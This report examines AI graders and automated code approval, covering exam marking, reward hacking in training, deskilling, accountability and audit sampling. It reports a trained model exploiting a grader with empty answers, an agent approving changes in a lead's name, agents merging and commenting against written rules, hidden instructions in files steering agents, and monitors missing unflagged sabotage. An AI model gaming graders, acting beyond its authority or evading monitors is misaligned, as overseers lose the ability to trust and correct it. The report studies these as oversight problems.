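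Better technology could answer some of these objections but not others. Exam boards can measure accuracy and bias, and a better machine might meet their standards. Ofqual's requirement for a person would exclude even a perfect machine until the rules changed. Better technology could answer only part of the objection about appeals. Students in England can challenge a mark and ask for a review, and Ofqual argues that an AI's explanation of its mark may be unreliable or missing. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told members of Parliament that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

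An exam board could let a human's mark replace the AI's on appeal. But students who appealed would then get a different kind of marker from students who didn't, which resembles the unfairness that Measurement Incorporated describes.

In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson says that agreement with human marks isn't enough to justify an automated marker. An exam board also needs evidence that the marks reflect the ability it set out to measure. This is the distinction between verification and validation again. A machine could match human marks by counting long words if good students used more of them, but it would stop matching once students learned what it counted.

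The industry thinks Ofqual should move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers get tired and their standards drift, which is why exam boards already use double marking and moderation. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers and referred uncertain ones to people. The association is right that AI should be compared with actual human marking. But it doesn't name the project, and the 91% figure doesn't show how large the disagreements were on the remaining answers or which students they affected.

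### What changes when the marker is a language model

Most of the evidence above comes from engines that developers trained on human scores for a particular test. A general language model can mark a new question from instructions alone, which saves the cost of building an engine for each one. Williamson lists three drawbacks for exam boards: the same essay may get a different mark the second time, nobody outside the AI company can fully specify the training data, and even experts can't trace how the model reached its mark.

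Training data can introduce bias that doesn't come from the markers. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* (2025), Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o score a public collection of more than 25,000 student essays and, separately, infer each writer's gender and whether English was their first language. GPT-4o could infer first language to some extent. When it correctly identified students as non-native English speakers, its scoring errors for them were larger.

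This is a correlation, and it could arise without bias if essays with the most obvious signs of a second language are harder to score. Still, the result shows that removing names from essays may not be enough to hide who wrote them. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one could be fairer or better at guessing about the writer. An exam board would therefore have to repeat the test on the model it planned to use.

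### When the verdict becomes a reward

AI developers also use AI graders to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. With an AI grader, one round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to each of a set of questions.
2. The grader scores them, perhaps by comparing each with a known correct answer.
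3. The training program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The adjusted model starts the next round.

Suppose the grader is flawed and rewards 80% of empty answers, which announce a solution without giving one, but 50% of honest attempts. At first the model writes an empty answer only once in 1,000 attempts. When it does, the answer usually scores above average, so the third step makes the model slightly more likely to write one. In the next round the model writes more empty answers, and the grader rewards more of them.

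A simple model of the process shows how fast this goes. Let a be the average reward for honest attempts, b the average reward for empty ones, and η the size of each adjustment. Each round then multiplies the odds of an empty answer by

e^(η(b − a))

With η = 0.1, this is e^0.03, or about 1.03. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, half of the answers are empty after about 230 rounds, and 99% are empty after about 150 more. Meanwhile, the average reward has risen from 50% to almost 80%, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

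A test of the grader before training would hardly have detected the flaw, because when one answer in 1,000 is empty, the flaw adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate. Similarly, 20 badly scored essays barely showed in a kappa of 0.87. Unlike the model, though, the students didn't respond to the error by all writing dialogues.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this problem. The researchers were training a model on reasoning problems, using a larger language model to compare its replies with reference answers. Training collapsed when the model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The grader accepted these replies, even though they consisted of openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" with no solution after them.

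The researchers then tried ten such empty replies on various AI graders and several sets of problems. In the worst cases, the graders accepted up to 80%. Even a single colon sometimes passed. These graders were given the correct answer and only had to compare the reply with it, which should be easier than marking an essay.

To fix the fault, the team trained a new grader with about 20,000 extra examples of opening sentences labelled as wrong, and the new grader accepted almost none of the empty replies. But the team knew which examples to add because the failed training run had already exposed the weakness, and later training could expose another.

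### A few meetings or a million

In Texas, the scoring engine grades three written answers per student in a year's reading and writing test, and the student can't see which sentence earned the marks. An AI training run with 100 questions per round and eight answers to each would produce 800,000 grades in 1,000 rounds. Each of those grades adjusts the same model, whereas a trick that one student finds doesn't automatically spread to other students.

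Students may eventually learn what the marking engine rewards. Williamson lists gaming among the risks of AI marking, and a coaching company could test thousands of essays on a similar engine and sell what it learned. That would bring exams closer to the training case.

The two settings also differ in which errors do the most damage. A student has only a few marks, so one random error can matter a great deal, as it would have for the Lowell student with a zero. Over hundreds of thousands of verdicts in training, random errors mostly cancel out, so they slow learning without pushing the model toward any particular kind of answer. But if the grader consistently overrates some kind of bad answer, the model will be pushed toward it, even if such answers are so rare at first that no sample of ordinary work would contain one. Average agreement with people is therefore a poor test for a grader used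 in training. Developers need to know how it handles answers written to fool it, and they have to keep checking throughout training because the model will start producing answers it never wrote at the start.

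## What do people stop learning when they stop reviewing?

A team that stops reviewing code loses a regular source of knowledge about its system, and its members may get worse at judging code. The team also collects fewer of the rejections and edits it needs to correct its automated judges. Counts of reverts and incidents won't show any of this at first. The best evidence on skill comes from medicine and is mixed, and the evidence on the other two losses is thinner.

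### How reviewing spreads knowledge

A programmer who reviews a colleague's change to the billing program learns where the program calculates discounts and why somebody wanted a new discount. If the calculation breaks while the colleague is on holiday, the reviewer knows where to look.

Over many changes, review spreads knowledge of the code across a team. Suppose a team has eight programmers and one part of its program changes four times a year. Each time, a randomly chosen programmer writes the change and another reviews it. The chance that a given programmer neither writes nor reviews any of the four changes is (6/8)⁴, or about 32%, so after a year an average of 5.5 of the eight have written or read code in that part. Without reviewers, the average falls to about 3.3. If agents write the changes and other agents approve them, it can fall to zero. Real teams tend to give work to people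 who already know the code, so knowledge spreads less evenly than in this example. Reading a change also usually teaches less than writing it.

Houck adds that review taught junior engineers how experienced developers think. Houck also reports that the team behind RADAR, Meta's automated review system, recognises that expanding automation could weaken this learning, and wants engineering organisations to monitor it.

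The Claude Code team likewise uses review both to find problems and to build a shared understanding of the code. According to Wang, the team tries to minimise the time people spend on review without raising the rates of reverts and incidents. Those rates reflect only how well problems are caught, so a team could keep both from rising while its members understood less of the program every month.

### Does anyone need to understand the whole program?

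According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of how all the parts of its code work together. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary on InfoQ's article, quotes the team as saying "we don't think anyone needs to". According to the commentary, people instead ask Claude to explain whichever part they need, when they need it.

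For most large programs, including those written by hand, probably nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. Google's early reviewers wanted more than one person to know each part, which requires far less than one person knowing everything. Asking Claude also has advantages over asking a colleague, who may be asleep, may remember last year's version, or may have left the company.

The claim that nobody needs such a model is harder to accept. An explanation on request helps only people who realise they need one, and a programmer changing the billing code may not suspect that another part of the program depends on it. Claude's explanation may also repeat a misunderstanding it had when it wrote the code. The commentary similarly objects that a team in this position needs a good way to detect when Claude is confidently wrong.

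Some of the necessary knowledge, such as the exception for the installation fee, isn't in the code. For this kind of knowledge, Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* recommends involving domain experts for security-sensitive code, a lawyer for questions of legal risk, and product managers and designers for product sense. This is sensible, but the security experts presumably learned much of what they know by writing and reading such code. If new engineers do little of either, the company will eventually need another way to train the experts' successors.

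Some practitioners had worried about this before the Claude Code team published its account. In mabl's *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026), a developer recalls that after one of the first projects the company shipped with a new agent framework, a teammate worried less about bad code than about shipping a change that nobody had a mental model of. The developer argues that the problems appear later, when the code breaks and its owner doesn't know where to start, or when a reviewer approves a change they can't evaluate. If that is right, a loss of understanding also makes the remaining human reviews worse.

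### What people remember of code they made with AI

In a LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written code as thoroughly as human-written code, but people can misjudge their own understanding. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested what students remembered, comparing 29 who did programming tasks with AI help and 26 who did them without.

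| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Average time on the third task | 5.9 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Accurately recalled a line of code right afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Couldn't recall any line right afterwards | 24% | 4% |
| Couldn't recall any line at a later test | 41% | 4% |

The students with AI produced better work but remembered less of it. This may be partly because they spent only about half as long on the third task. Recalling a line is also a rough measure of understanding, because a programmer can know how a billing program works without being able to quote it. Still, someone who can't recall any line of a program they just handed in probably doesn't understand in detail how it works.

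### Doctors who examine patients without AI again

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Researchers measure doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

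Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with examinations done without it in the three months after. By then, the doctors were using AI for some patients and not for others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

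| | Before AI was introduced | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, or 39 more than they did. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

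A more serious possibility is that the mix of patients examined without AI changed. The researchers didn't assign examinations to AI at random. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the other patients would fall even if no doctor had lost any skill. The researchers adjusted for other factors and still found lower detection after AI was introduced, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded. The review also notes that the two periods were short and could differ because of the season or a longer trend. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

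A larger trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
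| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%. Three of the less experienced doctors each did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the group gained experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

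The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once people stop using the software. They cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance over the screen when the software is on, which might explain how the habit forms.

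But they also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates didn't fall after AI was introduced. Its design is closer to that of the Polish study, and it contradicts the Polish result more directly. A small study goes further. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked at the later work of six doctors and reported better results from those who had trained with AI.

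Evidence from programming is just as mixed. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners with an AI code generator wrote code faster and better, and did no worse when they later had to work without it. The generator used an early OpenAI model, far weaker than today's agents, so the beginners may have had to do more of the thinking themselves than users of today's agents do.

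### From doing the work to reviewing it

All of these studies concern AI that helps people do a task. None followed people who had stopped reviewing work, so applying the results to code review is an inference.

Colonoscopy may be the closer comparison, because the doctor, like a reviewer, is looking for something wrong. But a doctor with detection software still looks at every patient's bowel, while a programmer whose team lets AI approve changes may not open them at all. Bainbridge's point about lost practice would then apply more strongly to the programmer. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a quick visual skill, whereas judging a code change depends more on knowledge of the program. A programmer may lose that knowledge just because the program has changed, even if they still read code as well as ever.

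### The corrections that an organisation stops collecting

When a reviewer rejects or edits a change, the organisation learns something about what it wants. It also learns whether its automated judges are still working.

Suppose a company has a risk classifier that labels 8,000 changes a month as low risk. In 1% of them the label is wrong, because the change has a fault serious enough that the company wouldn't want it merged. When a reviewer objects to one of these changes, the company records a disagreement and uses it to adjust the classifier. The number of disagreements is

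N × d × c × r

In the formula for escaped defects, N is now the number of changes labelled low risk, d is the share with the wrong label, c is the share that people examine, and r is the chance that a reviewer notices the fault.

Now suppose the classifier's share of wrong labels doubles to 2%, perhaps because the company starts selling under new contracts that weren't in its training data.

| How people review the low-risk changes | Agreement with the classifier before the drift | Disagreements per month before | Disagreements per month after |
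| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them, carefully (r = 50%) | 99.5% | 40 | 80 |
| All of them, hurriedly (r = 5%) | 99.95% | 4 | 8 |
| A random 10%, carefully | 99.5% | 4 | 8 |
| A random 1%, carefully | 99.5% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If people carefully review every change, they would easily notice monthly disagreements with the classifier doubling from 40 to 80. If they review 10% of changes, they would see a rise from about 4 to 8, which is much less clear, because eight or more disagreements would occur by chance in about one month in 20 even if the classifier hadn't changed. If they review only 1%, they would find no disagreements in about 45% of months after the drift.

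Hurried review is the most misleading case, because the classifier appears to have improved when the reviewers have become worse. Suppose the company lets the classifier approve more changes whenever reviewers object to fewer than 0.2% of the ones they see. Careful reviewers object to 0.5%, so the company changes nothing. Hurried reviewers object to only 0.05% before the drift and 0.1% after it, so the company would let the classifier approve more changes in either case. The reviewers then see that the company trusts the classifier more, which gives them another reason to hurry.

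When a company sends people only the changes that a classifier labels high-risk, reviewers can report that a change didn't need their attention, but they never see a dangerous change that was labelled low-risk. If the company tunes the classifier on these reports alone, every adjustment makes it more permissive.

This example uses invented figures, but it shows that the number of careful reviews matters more than the share of work reviewed. People in Texas score a random tenth of test answers, which is more than enough to detect a fault that affects many students, but reviewing a tenth of a small company's changes may produce only four disagreements a month.

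Incidents can replace some of the missing corrections. The Claude Code team tests its AI reviewer on past incidents, and those test cases don't depend on routine reviews. But the team gets these cases only after something has gone wrong, and it gets none from changes that work but that nobody wanted.

A second AI model also produces disagreements, but somebody has to decide which model is right. paddo has Claude judge whether the other models' findings are correct, so Claude's own errors may go uncorrected. paddo says of Grok, one of the reviewers, "I just like that it disagrees," but admits never scoring the reviewers and doesn't know whether Grok adds anything to what Codex finds.

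### What people could learn instead

These losses matter less if the reviews companies give up weren't teaching anyone much. More than half of Vercel's approvals had no comments even before it automated any. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study in which only 26% of 911 developers said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review. A reviewer who doesn't know why a colleague made a change won't learn much from approving it.

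Even review comments may have taught less than people assume. In a study of review comments at Microsoft, the largest group only suggested tidier code. An author can apply such a comment without learning anything new about the system, and an AI reviewer can write it. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, cites the same study but says that, apart from the small share about defects, the comments were about teaching, sharing context, better approaches and team norms.

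People may also learn more from the work that replaces routine review. In a conversation on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, a member of the Claude Code team says that delegating implementation to Claude has "freed up a lot of our time to think about more creative work", such as what experience the product should give its users. Someone deciding how an annual discount should work will probably ask which fees it covers, a question that may never occur to someone approving twenty routine changes to the billing program.

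This is a strong argument for dropping routine approvals if people spend the saved time on design and difficult cases. Some of that time evidently goes into producing more code. The number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's main shared codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, and Osmani reports that the typical engineer there merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Engineers therefore have more changes to keep up with, and they could learn faster than before and still understand a smaller share of the codebase.

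Experienced engineers are also better placed to benefit than new ones. The Claude Code team member recalls often having to tell earlier models which files they had failed to check, which required already knowing the code well. Osmani describes a post by an engineer at another large company who, two weeks into the job, was spending whole days pressing enter to accept code that nobody read. An engineer in that position has lost the old way of learning the system and hasn't gained the more creative work that was supposed to replace it.

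## Who is responsible for work that no person accepted?

Software can check work and use authority that people give it, but it can't be held responsible for the result. The company that uses it stays responsible to its customers and has to decide which of its people answer for what the software approves. Laws on human oversight cover certain decisions, such as lending and hiring, and leave most software and office work to the company's judgement.

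### Three meanings of a signature

A person's name on an approval can mean that they checked the work, that they had the authority to accept it, or that they are responsible if it goes wrong. All three are true when a colleague reads a change and approves it, but when approval is automated, some can be true without the others.

Adam Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Manji's paper, describes what he found in his own records from a period when merges at the company needed a second person's approval. A coding agent submitted all 86 approvals that his GitHub account gave to his engineers' pull requests, and GitHub recorded each one as his own. Of the 263 merges under the rule, 71 (27%) relied only on approvals like these. Manji had kept no record of which approvals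 he had decided himself and which he had left to the agent.

The agent may have reviewed those changes carefully, so this isn't necessarily a failure of checking. But nobody can now show which of them Manji authorised, and his name is on changes he may never have heard of. Similar gaps appear in other arrangements:

| How the approval happened | Who checked | Who had authority | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
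| An engineer approves without reading | Nobody | The engineer | The engineer |
| An agent reviews and approves through the lead's account | The agent | The lead, if they delegated the decision | The lead, perhaps without knowing of the change |
| A bot approves under a company rule | The bot | Whoever made the rule | Nobody in particular, unless the company names someone |

Giving agents their own accounts would at least make the record accurate. According to Pipeline Mag, GitHub already prevents its own Copilot agent from approving changes in a person's name, but it doesn't prevent other companies' agents from doing so when they use a person's login. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), a team member recommends a separate identity for Claude because it makes Claude's actions easier to audit. An auditor could then see that an agent approved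 a change, but the company would still have to decide whether the agent was allowed to approve it and who is responsible for the change.

### Separation of duties

Under separation of duties, the person who makes a change cannot be the only one to approve it. Accountants use the same rule when they bar the employee who enters a supplier's invoice from approving the payment. A thief then needs an accomplice, and two people have to miss an honest mistake before it does harm.

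If one Claude agent writes a billing change and another approves it, the record shows two accounts, but much of the protection of independent review may be missing. The agents have similar blind spots, and one person may control both. An employee who can edit both the writing agent's instructions and the reviewing agent's policy can push a change through alone. An outsider might do the same by hiding instructions in a file that both agents read. Using another company's model as the reviewer wouldn't help if one employee controls both agents.

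Teams can lose the second person without noticing. GitHub's Copilot gained the ability to approve pull requests in September 2026, as reported by Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*. In its guidance to companies, Anthropic warns that a required number of approvals isn't enough to guarantee separation of duties, because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number. It recommends these settings instead:

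- Require approval from code owners, who are responsible for particular parts of the code. Give every part an owner, and make sure the owners are people.
- Cancel existing approvals when somebody adds new code, so that an approval can't cover code the approver never saw.
- Switch off the option to bypass the rules.
- Keep code owners' login details away from agents. This would have kept the agent at Bashi AI from approving in Manji's name.

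Settings enforce rules more reliably than written instructions do. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a software project whose agents had a written rule never to merge. On 24 September an agent merged a change anyway. Four days later Grazier enforced the rule with a server permission, and by mid-November no agent had merged again. Grazier's ban on comments in the code remained a written instruction, and the agents added about 1,200 comments in seven weeks.

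The permission ensures that a person with authority merges every change, but it doesn't ensure that the person reads it. Grazier's project received 2,364 commits in its first 108 days, or about 22 a day, and agents wrote most of them.

Anthropic's Claude Code team follows a looser rule for most of its code. Wang explains that the author can be the only person involved in a merge. Such a merge lacks separation of duties in the usual sense, however many times Claude has reviewed the change. The team still requires a second person for the most critical parts. For example, a code owner must approve every change to the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. This arrangement is consistent with Anthropic's guidance if the remaining code doesn't need separation of duties, which depends on what a dishonest or careless author could do with it.

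### What auditors require

Vercel uses a model to approve low-risk changes to its website code, and says this doesn't conflict with SOC 2, an audit in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. Vercel argues that audit frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". The company has to authorise, document, test and approve changes in a consistent way that an auditor can check. Vercel adds that its records have improved because every change now comes with a written risk assessment, while many used to have only an approval.

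The SOC 2 criteria mostly support Vercel. Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its software, and doesn't mention a human reader. But under the accompanying guidance, managers should separate incompatible duties, or use alternative controls where that isn't practical. A company that drops the second person should therefore expect to explain what replaces them.

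PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, distinguishes review from approval. It permits automated code review, but if a company reviews code manually, the reviewer must be somebody other than the author. Separately, it requires documented approval of changes by "authorized parties". It isn't obvious that a bot can be such a party, so an assessor would have to decide. A company could argue that the managers who approved the bot's rules have authorised the changes too.

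Meta is more cautious about financial reporting. Its RADAR system doesn't automatically approve human-written changes to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and Adams and colleagues count this code among the areas "where constraints require human judgment". The Act requires a company's managers to assess its financial controls and its top executives to certify its financial reports personally, but it doesn't mention code review. An executive who could face prosecution for a false certification has good reason to want a person to approve each change, whether or not an auditor would insist on it.

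So the two companies' policies are compatible. Vercel's reading of SOC 2 is sound, but it doesn't show that an auditor would accept automated approval for every kind of code, and Vercel still sends payment changes to a person. The written assessments can also be wrong. Vercel's model labels a change low risk when it finds no evidence of risk, so an auditor may find a tidy explanation for a wrong label.

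### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They generally don't have to approve each result, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

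Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Systems in fields that the Act lists | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The listed fields include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A system on the market before these dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union will also let the Commission limit Article 14 for regulated products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

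Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a specific law permits or the person has explicitly agreed to. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

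A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the machine's result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. European data protection authorities also say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision.

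American rules vary more. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys state laws and bills that require a person to be involved in automated decisions. Virginia requires only "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, while Washington requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Texas prohibits the use of algorithms to deny such benefits.

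Most of the work in which AI now takes over acceptance falls outside these rules. A change to a program, an architecture document or a research proposal isn't a decision about an individual, so Article 22 doesn't cover its approval. The AI Act also doesn't treat an ordinary coding agent as high-risk. Even if an agent changes a bank's credit-scoring program, Article 14 covers how people oversee the scoring but not who approved the new code. The company is still bound by its contracts and general law, so it can't refuse to refund a customer overcharged by the billing program because a bot approved the change. But these laws don't determine who inside the company should answer for the mistake.

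### Blame without control

One bad answer is to blame the nearest human operator of an automated system, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". Elish argues that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The valve stayed open, and the operators who relied on the light took much of the blame.

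An engineer who approves a change because an agent reports that all tests pass is in a similar position. But some approvers have the time and information to find a fault and don't look. Counting every blamed approver as a crumple zone would excuse this negligence too, so it matters what the approver could realistically have done.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects to the oversight requirement itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. As a result, he argued, the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person who supposedly guards against errors. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt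 the algorithm.

Experiments on inattentive approval support the first step. The second is harder to test, since nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected without the promise of human oversight. Some American bills do create the incentive Green describes. Khan writes that in practice "even a cursory review can become an escape clause," because under some versions any human review, of a healthcare document for example, exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI.

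Other bills are meant to protect the reviewer. One in California would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Another would require anyone reviewing an algorithm's recommendation about an employee to gather independent evidence. An early version of a third would have banned performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting a model's advice. That ban would help a hurried approver most, because the right to reject a model's output is little use to someone who would miss their targets by rejecting it.

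### The case for a named owner

The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it." Whoever merges a change is responsible for it, however much of the work Claude did. After the merge, the author and the engineers on call watch for problems.

Photoroom's *senior claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* gives two reasons to name a person as responsible. When a serious system fails, customers and regulators will want to know who was responsible, and they won't accept "the workflow" as an answer. The lessons also have to reach somebody who can change the system. Without an owner, a team may correct faulty invoices, for example, but leave in place whatever let the mistake through.

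The same article argues that ownership can't start at code review, because by then the work exists and rejecting it feels like slowing everyone down. Engineers who can only approve or reject at the end "would bear responsibility without having had control", which is similar to Elish's argument. Photoroom therefore wants whoever is accountable for a decision to be able to shape it from the start.

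It can also be unclear who owns a change. In July 2026, Claude Tag, an agent that works in a team's Slack channels, was landing 65% of the Claude Code team's product changes, according to the conversation that Willison published. Several people can steer one session, and the agent can start work by itself when somebody reports a bug. "You land it, you own it" can apply to such a change only if the team names an owner. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends recording who asked for the work, what the agent produced and who approved it. That record helps identify possible owners, but the person who reported a bug shouldn't become responsible for a fix they never saw.

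### An approver who couldn't have read the work

Suppose a company names an engineer as the owner of its billing program. Agents submit 40 changes a day, averaging 300 lines each. Reading them all at 500 lines an hour would take 24 hours, so the engineer approves them based on the agents' reports. One change wrongly applies customers' discounts to the installation fee, and the company loses money for months.

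The engineer's approval carried authority, but it was never evidence of checking, as dividing the number of lines by the reading speed would have shown. If the company disciplines the engineer for not reading the change, it blames them for a workload that somebody else set. Green's criticism also applies, because the company could truthfully but misleadingly assure its customers that a person approves every change. If the decision had been a loan refusal, European regulators probably wouldn't have counted the engineer's click as human involvement.

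Removing the owner wouldn't solve this, because somebody would still have to correct the invoices and find out why no check compared the discount with the sales contracts.

The owner's powers determine what they can fairly answer for. If the engineer could have limited the number of changes, required a test against the contracts or paused the agents, it's reasonable to hold them responsible for not doing so, even though they couldn't have read the faulty change. If only the head of the department could do those things, the head is the real owner, even if the engineer's name is on the approval. "You land it, you own it" is a good rule for deciding who must respond when something breaks, but it becomes unfair when the company treats the person who merged the change as if they could have checked it.

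## How can people oversee work they no longer accept one by one?

People can oversee work that AI accepts by reading a random sample of it, planting errors to test the checkers, and having someone other than the producer set the criteria for success in advance. This takes much less time than reading everything. But people find bad work in the sample only after it has gone into use, and the criteria cover only problems that someone anticipated, so people still need to review anything irreversible before it takes effect.

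### Random audits

In a random audit, a person carefully examines some of the items that an AI has already accepted. Suppose a share p of those items is bad. One randomly chosen item is good with probability 1 − p, so n items are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad item, the auditor needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

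n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of the items are bad, the auditor has to examine 299. If 0.1% are bad, the number rises to 2,995.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad item. If the auditor recognises only a share r of them, each examined item reveals a problem with probability p × r, which replaces p in the formula. An auditor who misses half of the bad items therefore needs about twice as large a sample:

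| Share of items that are bad | Auditor recognises all | Auditor recognises 50% | Auditor recognises 13.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,202 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 22,026 |

The last column uses the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. An auditor with time to read should do better than those testers, but one who fits audits in between other tasks might not.

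As with routine reviews, the number of audits matters more than the share of work they cover, which favours big companies. At 20 minutes per item, 299 audits take about 100 hours, which is little for a company that merges thousands of changes a day. A small team that audits ten changes a week needs 30 weeks, and may have switched to another model by then.

An audit that compares only final numbers will miss some faults however large the sample is. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer was within the allowed margin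 and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. An audit of the final numbers alone would have an r of zero for this fault.

Omissions are also hard to recognise, because the auditor has to notice something that isn't there. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made with speech recognition, but that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. Auditors may also disagree about what counts as an omission. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint that nobody had applied. Of 36 notes that doctors wrote by hand for the six patients with omissions, 21 left out the same item as the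 AI draft. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft with the invented splint removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

### Why audits must include low-risk work

Auditors who look only at high-risk work, like reviewers who see nothing else, never see the dangerous items that the software labelled safe.

Human reviewers at large AI developers can't see what their AI monitors fail to flag, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these records, and people then read about 50 of them. Reading those 50 can show whether the flags are justified, but not what the monitors miss among the 50 to 100 million records that Pistillo and colleagues estimate the company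 produces each week.

If people also read 50 random unflagged records a week, they would reach 299 in six weeks, which would probably be enough to expose a fault that affects 1% of records. A sample that size would be almost useless against sabotage in one record in a million, for which the formula requires about three million audits. Companies need targeted searches for very rare dangers, and random audits to find what those searches miss.

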